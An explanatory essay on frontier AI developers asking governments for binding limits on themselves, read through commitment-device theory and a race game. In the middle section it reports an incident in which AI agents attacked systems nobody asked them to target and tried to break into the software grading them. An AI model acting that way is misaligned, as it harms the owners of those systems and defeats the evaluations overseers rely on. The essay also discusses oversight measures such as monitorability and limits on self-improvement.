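# AI developers who ask for binding limits on themselves: legal prohibitions as commitment devices in the AI race

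## What does it mean for a company to ask to be prohibited from something?

A commitment device is an arrangement that a person or organisation makes now to remove a later option, or make it less attractive, so that they keep to a plan. The idea became relevant to AI policy in the autumn of 2026, when the leaders of several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far) called on governments for rules that would restrict their own work. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports such calls from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on 30 November alone. Such a rule is an external prohibition, meaning that someone other than the developer, usually a state, makes and enforces it. It either forbids an act or allows it only with safeguards in place.

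Most of the requests concern pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safeguards can keep up, without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing is a vague term that "can mean almost anything until somebody attaches a calendar to it", according to TechRadar's September article *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. A red line is simpler. It is a capability, use or behaviour of AI that a rule forbids outright. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders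 would draw one by permanently banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

These requests are odd because a company that thinks an act is dangerous could simply not do it, which raises the question of what a law would add. As TechRadar pointed out, the developers already control their own research schedules and release calendars. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said that their pleas struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". It is also possible for a company to hold back alone, since Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

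It is reasonable to be suspicious when a company asks to be prohibited from something, but people sometimes have good reason to want fewer options. Economists and philosophers worked out the theory of such situations long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Ulysses and the mast

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he orders his crew to hold their course whatever he does, plugs their ears with wax, and has them tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he struggles to get loose, but the crew keep rowing.

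The social theorist Jon Elster built an account of self-binding around this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Under Elster's definition, as the philosopher Bruno Verbeek sets it out, an agent binds herself when she does something at one moment that leaves her with fewer alternatives at a later moment than she would otherwise have had, and with no new ones. The ropes remove Ulysses's option of steering towards the singing and give him no new options.

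According to Verbeek, Elster argues that Ulysses couldn't just resolve to sail past the Sirens because to prefer x to y is to choose x when both are on offer. If that is right, nobody ever acts against the preference of the moment, and a Ulysses who will prefer the Sirens once he hears them will go to them, whatever he decided beforehand. People who believe in willpower will find this too strong, but the case for binding oneself doesn't really need it. It is enough that resolutions sometimes fail and that one can see the failure coming.

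Thomas Schelling (1980), the economist who did most to bring the subject into social science, took his examples from ordinary life in an essay on self-command. People bite their nails after deciding to stop. They intend to save for Christmas and don't, so banks offer them special Christmas savings accounts. Schelling had first approached commitment through bargaining, where the point of giving up an option is its effect on somebody else. His "An Essay on Bargaining" is included in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A general who burns the bridge behind his own army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to plan for a fight.

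In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) calls these uses non-strategic and strategic precommitment. The traditional picture of a calm decision made to prevent an impulsive one later fits Ulysses well but the general badly, because the general may be calm throughout. An AI company that asks for a law might resemble either.

### The hockey players without helmets

Schelling's best-known example of people who would welcome a restriction comes from hockey. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from a hockey stick, and *Newsweek* asked why players generally didn't wear helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with the magazine's findings. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule from opponents. One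 unnamed player said it was foolish not to wear one, that he went without "because the other guys don't", and that if the league imposed a rule "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".

Later retellings have added details to the story. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, which takes the case from Schelling's 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, players voting in secret ballots almost always favoured a compulsory rule. Schelling's 1973 article cites no ballot. Its evidence is a remark by one player that, in *Newsweek*'s judgement, summed up the feelings of many. That is weak evidence of what most players thought, but the example depends only on whether a sensible person could hold both attitudes at once, and the reasoning can be laid out in steps.

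Suppose that a helmet makes a player slightly less effective, that he cares a good deal about his edge over the others, and that he also cares about his skull. He then ranks the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. The others wear helmets and he doesn't, which gives him an edge.
2. Everybody wears one. Nobody has an edge, and everybody is safer.
3. Nobody wears one. Nobody has an edge, and everybody is at risk.
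4. He alone wears one and plays at a disadvantage.

When he dresses for a game, he can't control what the other players choose. If they go bareheaded, he prefers the third outcome to the fourth, so he leaves his helmet off. If they wear helmets, he prefers the first to the second, so he still leaves it off. Game theorists call going bareheaded a dominant choice because it is better for him whatever the others do. Every other player reasons the same way, so they all end up with the third outcome, in which nobody wears a helmet, although they all prefer the second, in which everybody does.

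A league rule removes both the first outcome and the fourth, which he feared. Either everybody wears a helmet or nobody does, and since his edge is the same in both cases, he votes for the rule because it is safer. His vote is consistent with playing bareheaded, because in the dressing room he can decide only for himself, while the vote covers every player. Schelling calls situations with this structure a multi-person prisoner's dilemma.

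One detail of the quotation doesn't quite fit the dilemma. A player who goes bareheaded only because the others do might wear a helmet as soon as they did. He would then have no dominant choice, and the league would have two stable states, all helmets or no helmets, with everyone stuck in the worse one. Schelling thinks this difference matters more than the exact shape of the dilemma. In some situations, people will keep to the better outcome without enforcement once they confidently expect it, so they only need to switch together. In others, each person would still gain by defecting, so they need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each choice conditional on the rest. A credible joint announcement might therefore be enough for AI developers if they are in the first situation, but not if they are in the second.

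Schelling also noticed that compulsion can change what an act means. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks that of a baseball player who wears a batting helmet because the league requires it. Something similar could be true of AI developers. If a company delays a model by choice, investors may think it has fallen behind, but they would learn little about the company from a delay that the law imposes on everyone. This is an analogy, and testing it would require evidence from investors.

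### Rivals and later selves

Ulysses and the hockey player both want a constraint, but for different reasons, and the difference carries over to AI companies.

The hockey player has a collective action problem: each party does better by not holding back, though all would do better if all held back. Race incentives, meaning the gains from moving faster than rivals and the losses from falling behind, push AI developers to go faster than they think safe. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts think no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. Amodei likewise separates what Anthropic can do alone from what requires others. Anthropic could and did commit by itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, while limits on the rate of progress need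 other companies and probably the government. He writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Ulysses wants the ropes because of time inconsistency: he plans to do one thing later and will prefer another when the time comes, though he will have learned nothing relevant in between. He would have this problem even without competitors. A developer has it too if it sincerely plans to hold back a model that fails its safety tests, then finds reasons to release it once the model is finished and the money is spent. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but he is predicting what Anthropic will later choose under pressure, and his statement doesn't remove any of its options.

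VandeHei and Allen conflate the two problems when they write that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" (the columnists' own phrase, not a quotation from an executive). The hockey player wants a rule because he distrusts the other players, and Ulysses wants one because he distrusts himself. A company that would still want the law if it had no rivals is worried about its own later conduct, and one that would still want it if its leaders never wavered is worried about rivals.

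In practice, an observer will find it hard to tell Ulysses's problem from the hockey player's. After Green's injury, his teammate Don Awrey declared that he would start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said. Schelling remarks that television viewers in Boston knew Awrey did not wear one. His fright may have worn off, which would be Ulysses's problem, or he may have tried a helmet and found that it put him at a disadvantage against players without one, which would be the hockey player's.

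The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can leave the other unsolved. A developer that writes a safety limit into its own charter, and lets outsiders enforce it, has dealt with its later temptations. But its rivals can now overtake it with even more confidence, because they know it cannot respond. If a statute instead covers every developer but is easy to repeal, no company falls behind while it stands. But if a very profitable model is within reach and the developers all come to regret the limit, they can lobby together to remove it. Solving the hockey player's problem therefore requires a rule that covers every developer and a regulator that can see who is complying. To solve Ulysses's problem, the limit must be one that developers cannot undo, enforced by people who will not give in when developers ask to be released.

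A commitment that is very hard to undo blocks sensible revisions as well as reckless ones. Time inconsistency means changing one's mind without new information, but many changes of mind are responses to new information. A very rigid device suited Ulysses because Circe had told him exactly what the danger was, and he needed the ropes only until the ship was past it. A developer or a legislature that writes limits for future AI systems knows much less. If later research showed that a restricted method was safe, a rule that nobody could alter would keep it restricted anyway.

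### Wax for the rowers

Before he reached the Sirens, Ulysses had his crew tie him up, and he stopped their ears with wax. Elster came to think that he himself had paid too little attention to the wax.

Many writers have extended the Ulysses story from individuals to states. The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) describes their view that a people adopts a constitution to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. The chapter traces the comparison back to Spinoza, who observed that kings instruct their judges to disregard even the king if he commands something contrary to established law. This is self-binding in the full sense, because the instruction restrains the king who gives it.

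Elster was once sympathetic to this view but changed his mind. In the preface to his book, Elster (2000) credits the change to a criticism by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that political actors only ever want to bind others, never themselves. Elster finds the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. A majority that writes a constitution may well be restraining its opponents and successors more than itself. Using a rule to restrict someone else's choices is called others-binding.

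*Ulysses Rebound*, a later paper, disputes that this spoils the comparison with Ulysses. It argues that the "binding-others problem" rests on a confusion, because whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. On this view, a company bound by a law it neither wrote nor asked for is as committed as one that campaigned for it. That seems right about the law's effect, but it doesn't explain why anyone wanted the law, and Seip was concerned with motive.

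An industry-wide rule binds both the company that asked for it and its rivals. A company with the hockey player's problem wants the rule because it limits the others, and accepts the same limit on itself in return. A company with Ulysses's problem wants the limit on itself, and the limit on its rivals is a side effect. A company that only wants to weaken its competitors could ask for the same statute, which is why critics such as David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, speak of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms. The text of a proposal may hint at the company's motive, for instance if the burdens fall mostly on other firms, but it can't settle which motive the company had.

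The theory of commitment also doesn't show that the public should grant such requests. Schelling says in a footnote that when people are caught in a dilemma of this kind, organising a disciplined choice "is their problem, not necessarily ours". His examples include racketeers who enforce a code of silence and conspirators who organise a monopoly. They too would all be better off if someone could make each of them keep to the agreement. The public has its own stake in the safety of AI, and any argument for the rule has to rest on that stake as well as on the developers' convenience.

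### A request is not yet a rope

The companies also differ from Ulysses because he could order his crew to tie him up, while a company that wants a law has to persuade a legislature, which may refuse or pass something else. In early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws. By the definition that Verbeek reports, a company that publishes an essay in favour of a prohibition has not committed itself to anything, because it still has the same options as before.

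Until a law exists, outsiders must judge a company's sincerity mostly by its statements. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody enforces it, so sincere and insincere speakers can make it equally easily. Praise for a law that has no prospect of passing is close to cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that gives observers evidence of sincerity because an insincere party would have to give up too much to copy it. Anthropic's six-week delay might be one, depending on how much the company gave up by waiting.

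In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Krzysztof Pelc says he likes to ask his graduate students, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" Ulysses gives the sailors one set of orders when he is calm and another when he is frantic. A government may face the same problem if a company asks for limits at one time and lobbies against them at another.

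A company's request for a binding rule raises two questions. The first is whether the rule would change what developers do, given their rivals and their own later temptations. The second is whether the request is sincere. Sincerity doesn't determine whether the rule works, since a company might honestly want a rule that turns out to achieve nothing, or cynically ask for one that makes everyone safer.

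## What have AI developers actually asked for?

AI companies have asked governments to regulate them since at least 2023, but their requests have varied. Some would only make a developer publish information or let outsiders test its models. Others would let a government keep a model off the market or stop a company from training it. News coverage tends to describe all of these requests as pleas to be stopped, which is misleading because a company that asks to be required to publish its test results is not asking for a prohibition.

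### Licences, tests and disclosure, 2023 to early 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency would enforce safety standards and could take a licence away. Altman was asking for an external prohibition, since a company without a licence would not be allowed to do the work.

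Later that month Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a note about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They asked for an international body that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. They wanted it to leave ordinary systems alone, and The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying "similar standards to technology far below this bar". In the short term they wanted the leading companies to coordinate, through either a government-led project or a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability. OpenAI's leaders were therefore discussing a form of pacing more than three years before they returned to it in November 2026.

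Amodei testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. He said that new models should have to pass safety tests before public release, and that third parties and government security experts should run some of them. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed.

Anthropic then spent several years campaigning for something weaker. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then could have imposed pointless requirements and still missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency bills in California and New York in 2025, and another in Illinois in early 2026. These were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Transparency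 rules help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they give nobody the power to stop a model. Amodei's explanation is reasonable, though it doesn't fit perfectly with his testimony of July 2023, in which he had already asked for compulsory tests.

### The requests of June to September 2026

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to justify moving beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in widely used software. He proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which a qualified third party would test each powerful model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the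 government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four risks and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic's outline of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company that broke the rules would pay civil penalties tied to its global annual revenue, and the penalties would rise with each repeated violation.

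This power applied to deployment, not training. Amodei wrote that stricter measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Within six months he was asking for a power to stop training.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, put forward his own proposal in July. On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan's report put their number at more than 1,200. The letter differs from the other requests because most of these employees don't decide what their companies do. An engineer who wants the industry to slow down has the same problem as a company that does, because the work will probably continue without him if he stops. On 9 September, Reuters reported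 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He took the phrase from the employees' letter, which his essay links to, and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had sharply accelerated progress since roughly the summer. Second, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to break into the software grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage.

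His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Governments would require this of any company that did not volunteer. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

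Amodei says that some agreements of the second kind are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. He also writes that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risks more acute. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its direction. But the essay was a plan for what companies and governments should work towards, and it did not specify what a statute would say.

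### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, is the most detailed request so far. Common Dreams judged that it contains more explicit limits than the proposals of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Amodei calls it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so it is still some way from being a bill. Congress might at least consider it. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have joined the calls for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

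The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

Risk assessment would begin much earlier than under the laws Anthropic had supported before. A company would have to assess a new frontier model when it starts training it, when it starts using it internally, and when it releases it. According to the technology site Diario TI, the assessment would cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), the company's monitoring and its security. The company would also have to report serious incidents. The earlier trigger makes sense given the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were undergoing an evaluation rather than serving customers. A rule that applied only at release might well not have covered them.

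Embedded evaluators would check whether companies follow the safety practices they describe. Amodei compares them to the supervisors banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators and the risk assessments are meant to give a regulator the facts it would need to use the powers under the other principles, but neither would itself forbid a company anything.

The first of those powers comes with testing and auditing. Government agencies or government-licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber and national-security risks and for loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, as in the June plan, and now also its training or its use inside the company. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities would have to follow clear procedures when they did so.

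The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Amodei accepts AI as an assistant in this work. He wants to prevent the full form, in which an AI builds its successor and no human takes part, and he proposes to do it with a waiting period:

1. A developer finishes training a model that is much more capable than earlier ones.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, the developer may not use that model to advance its next frontier models. It may still use it for safety work.
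3. Human researchers use the time to study how the new model behaves.
4. If a qualified agency thinks they need longer, it can extend the wait. Otherwise the model may now help to build the next one.

Even if each model helped build the next and building took no time, a 60-day wait would limit a developer to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Real training takes months, so the practical limit would be lower. However, the wait does not restrict how much better each generation can be, and a developer might avoid it by taking many small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable". A statute would have to define that phrase carefully. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself, which Amodei admits is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

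The pacing principle concerns the size of each step in AI development. Some advocates of slower development would cap the computing power a company may use, but Amodei prefers capability thresholds. If a model passed a threshold and its developer had not improved safety and security to match, the authorities could block the model's training or deployment. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests CAISSI, which Anthropic already works with on testing. Diario TI notes that he proposes no specific values for the thresholds.

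The testing and pacing principles both include a power to block a model, but they appear to put the burden of proof on different parties. Under the testing principle, the authorities act because they have found that a particular model is too dangerous. Under the pacing principle, the developer has to meet a standard before it goes further, even if nobody has found a specific danger. The pacing principle is much harder on the developer, because the company can't go ahead if it knows too little about a model to show that it meets the standard.

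Amodei attached conditions to the whole package. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He also wants the domestic rules to come with tighter controls on exports to China.

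His case for a law rests partly on competition. Lotz reports his remark that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, so even a short delay can put a company at a disadvantage. His other argument doesn't depend on competition. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his claim that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If so, a law would be needed even if caution brought no competitive disadvantage, because careful developers cannot make up for a careless one. VandeHei and Allen quote his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

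Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, supports much of the plan but doubts that its milder parts would have much effect. He does not see how to specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. The major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless someone acts on a bad result. He also says that companies with embedded evaluators have not given them fully "employee-like" access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. These seem to be good objections to the disclosure parts of the plan, but they have less force against the waiting period, which a company either observes or doesn't. An inspector would still need to see how the company was using its newest model.

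Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause if every relevant country and company joined it, which Amodei has not said. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead during it, and a universal pause would remove that reason. He might still oppose one for his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

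Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It sets out two principles for shared standards among AI developers.

The first principle is that there should be limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Most of Amodei's worries are different. His plan lets a developer go on to the next level once its safeguards are good enough, and nothing in the five principles sets a final level. OpenAI's first principle would hold AI back to some extent even if researchers had solved the alignment problem, so in that respect it is the more radical proposal. But the limits are meant to change, and could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as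 human capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed people.

Their second principle resembles Amodei's pacing. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think the test at the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman considers this urgent because researchers can currently read the reasoning a model writes out as it solves a problem, but more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down.

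To locate the thresholds, OpenAI proposes a measure called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time, which may be only part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the passage has N words, and the model gave the word that actually came next in position i a probability of pᵢ, then

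perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the words in a passage. If a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model gives the text higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, which a developer could not go below until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

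OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve, whereas many tests become useless once models answer nearly every question correctly. But it has serious weaknesses as the basis for a rule. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Another is that a model predicts passages from its training data very well.

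Pachocki also conceded that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which looks like the more serious problem. A company could stop just short of the threshold and then make the model far more capable by teaching it to reason for longer, while its perplexity stayed about the same. The "other evaluations" would have to detect this, and OpenAI has not said what they are. Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, which is what the first principle is about, so somebody would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to which distance above human ability.

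OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them. Outsiders cannot yet check the figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Amodei still welcomed the decision as a step towards a common metric.

The two proposals differ greatly on enforcement. Amodei wants legislation, while Altman and Brockman write about shared standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal as one for AI labs to agree on. Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance, what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, or where the first limit should be. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He and Brockman do not request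 an external prohibition in the text of 30 November, but this does not mean that OpenAI opposes a law, since it had called for mandatory national rules in September.

This is a little surprising, because Altman and Brockman also give competition as their reason. They say shared standards would allow progress without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage", and they complain of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If OpenAI only needs to know that the others are holding back, published figures and a common standard might be enough. But "competitive disadvantage" suggests a dilemma like that of Schelling's hockey players, and in that case the proposal needs an enforcer, which it lacks.

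### The requests side by side

The table lists Amodei's November principles separately because they would have very different effects. A "conditional prohibition" bars a company from acting until it meets a requirement.

| Request | Who is bound | By whom | To what | On what condition | Penalty | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate, May 2023 | Developers above a scale of capability | A new US agency | No work without a licence | Compliance with safety standards | Loss of the licence | Conditional prohibition |
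| OpenAI's founders, May 2023 | Developers of superintelligence | An international body | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment | Compliance with safety standards | Restricted deployment | Testing and conditional prohibition |
| Amodei, Senate, July 2023 | Developers of powerful new models | The US government, with third-party testers | No release before safety tests | A pass in the tests | No release | Conditional prohibition |
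| Transparency laws that Anthropic supported, 2025–26 | Frontier developers | US states | Publishing safety procedures and tests, reporting incidents | None | Varies by state | Disclosure |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above the computing and financial thresholds | The US government | Independent evaluation; no release of dangerous models | No significant risk of catastrophe | Blocked release; fines tied to global revenue | Disclosure, testing and conditional prohibition |
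| Amodei, November: risk assessment and embedded evaluators | Frontier developers | US law | Assessing risks, reporting incidents, admitting inspectors | None | None specified | Disclosure and inspection |
| Amodei, November: testing and auditing | Frontier developers | Agencies or licensed third parties | Tests; no training, internal use or release of dangerous models | No unacceptable risk | Blocked training, use or release | Testing and conditional prohibition |
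| Amodei, November: speed limit | Developers with a much more capable new model | US law, with an agency that can extend the wait | Not using the model to build its successors | 60 to 90 days have passed | None specified | Temporary prohibition |
| Amodei, November: pacing | Developers whose models pass a capability threshold | A qualified agency | No further training or deployment | Safeguards that match the capability | Blocked training or deployment | Conditional prohibition |
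| OpenAI, November | Developers of superintelligence | Nobody named | Staying below capability limits | Proof of sufficient safeguards | None | Shared standard |

Almost every prohibition in the table is conditional. The companies have asked governments to make them wait, pass tests or improve their safeguards, after which they could continue. None of these requests is for a permanent prohibition of the kind in the Casar and Sanders bill. OpenAI's limit on superintelligence comes closest, but OpenAI expects the limit to rise.

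The penalties are the least developed part of these proposals. Anthropic's June plan includes fines that grow with a company's revenue. The published summaries of Amodei's November essay mention no penalty for breaking the waiting period, which may be the essay's most original idea. A company that expected its newest model to put it far ahead of rivals might think a modest fine worth paying, so no one can say how strongly the rule would bind without knowing the penalty.

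### Developers who have asked for less

Other leading developers have made vaguer requests. On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". Neither man committed to a particular rule in these remarks. Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has supported Amodei's general direction.

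Meta has been the most reluctant. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's report *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He pointed out that Meta had voluntarily held back one of its own models. TechRadar made much the same point about developers' control of their own schedules. Some Meta employees evidently disagree, since Nolan counts them among the 1,200. A law like the one Amodei proposes would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg wanted it.

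## Would a binding rule change what competing developers do?

A law that covered every American developer would change what Meta or Anthropic does only if breaking it left the company worse off than obeying it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large a penalty that would take.

### Two developers and a fine

Two developers, A and B, can each pace or race. If both pace, each gets 10. A developer that races alone takes business worth 4 from the other. Each developer that races also adds a risk of an accident that would hurt both, with an expected harm of 3 to each of them. (Expected harm is the size of a loss times its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 counts as 3.) The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

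| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **A races** | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only one developer races, it gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 and its rival gets 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If both race, neither wins business from the other and each suffers both harms, so each gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

If B paces, A gets 11 by racing or 10 by pacing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing or 3 by pacing. Racing is better for A by 1 in either case, because it gains or keeps 4 in business and does A 3 in harm. The harm from B's racing falls on A whatever A does, so it doesn't affect A's decision. A also ignores the 3 in harm that its own racing does to B. If A had to count that too, racing would bring 6 in harm against 4 in business, and A would pace. B is in the same position, so both race and get 4 each.

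Suppose a government fines racers. Racing was better by 1, so any expected penalty above 1 makes pacing better, whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If inspectors catch one racer in four, the fine must exceed 4. If they catch one in twenty, it must exceed 20, which is more than a lone racer earns. Heavier fines can therefore make up for weak inspection only up to the amount a company could pay.

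If a rule binds both developers and the penalty is large enough, both pace and each gets 10 instead of 4. A rule that bound only A would cut A's payoff from 4 to 3. A can therefore race while lobbying for a limit on both, just as a hockey player can play without a helmet but vote to require helmets for everyone.

### Changing the numbers

The example is a prisoner's dilemma because a developer that races alone does better than it would if both paced. Suppose instead that when A races alone, B still loses business worth 4, but half of those customers wait and buy from nobody. A now gains only 2 and ends up with 10 + 2 − 3 = 9, less than the 10 it would get if both paced. If B raced, A would still race too, because it would get 4 rather than 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer wants to pace if the other does, like the hockey players who would have worn helmets if everyone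 else had.

An announcement might be enough here, but only if the developers trust it. If A thinks that B will pace with probability p, A's average payoff is 10p + 3(1 − p) from pacing and 9p + 4(1 − p) from racing, so pacing is better only when p is above one half. A fine for racing would still be useful. An expected penalty above 1 would make pacing the better choice even for a developer that distrusted its rival, and the government might never have to collect the fine.

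People disagree about which of these games AI developers are playing. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper rejects this view, arguing that these supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

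People also disagree about the harm. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. Suppose that B puts that chance at zero. B then believes each developer gets 10 whether both pace or both race, so it sees no benefit in the rule and will oppose it if compliance is any burden. B is also harder to deter. Because it sees no harm in racing, racing is worth 4 to it, so if the chance of detection is one in four, the fine must exceed 16.

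A fine of 5 would then leave A worse off than no law. Only A would pace, so it would get 3 instead of the 4 it would get without a law. A worried developer should therefore want a fine large enough to make its least worried rival pace too. Zuckerberg's suggestion that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary may put Meta closer to B's position than to A's, though he could have other reasons for saying it.

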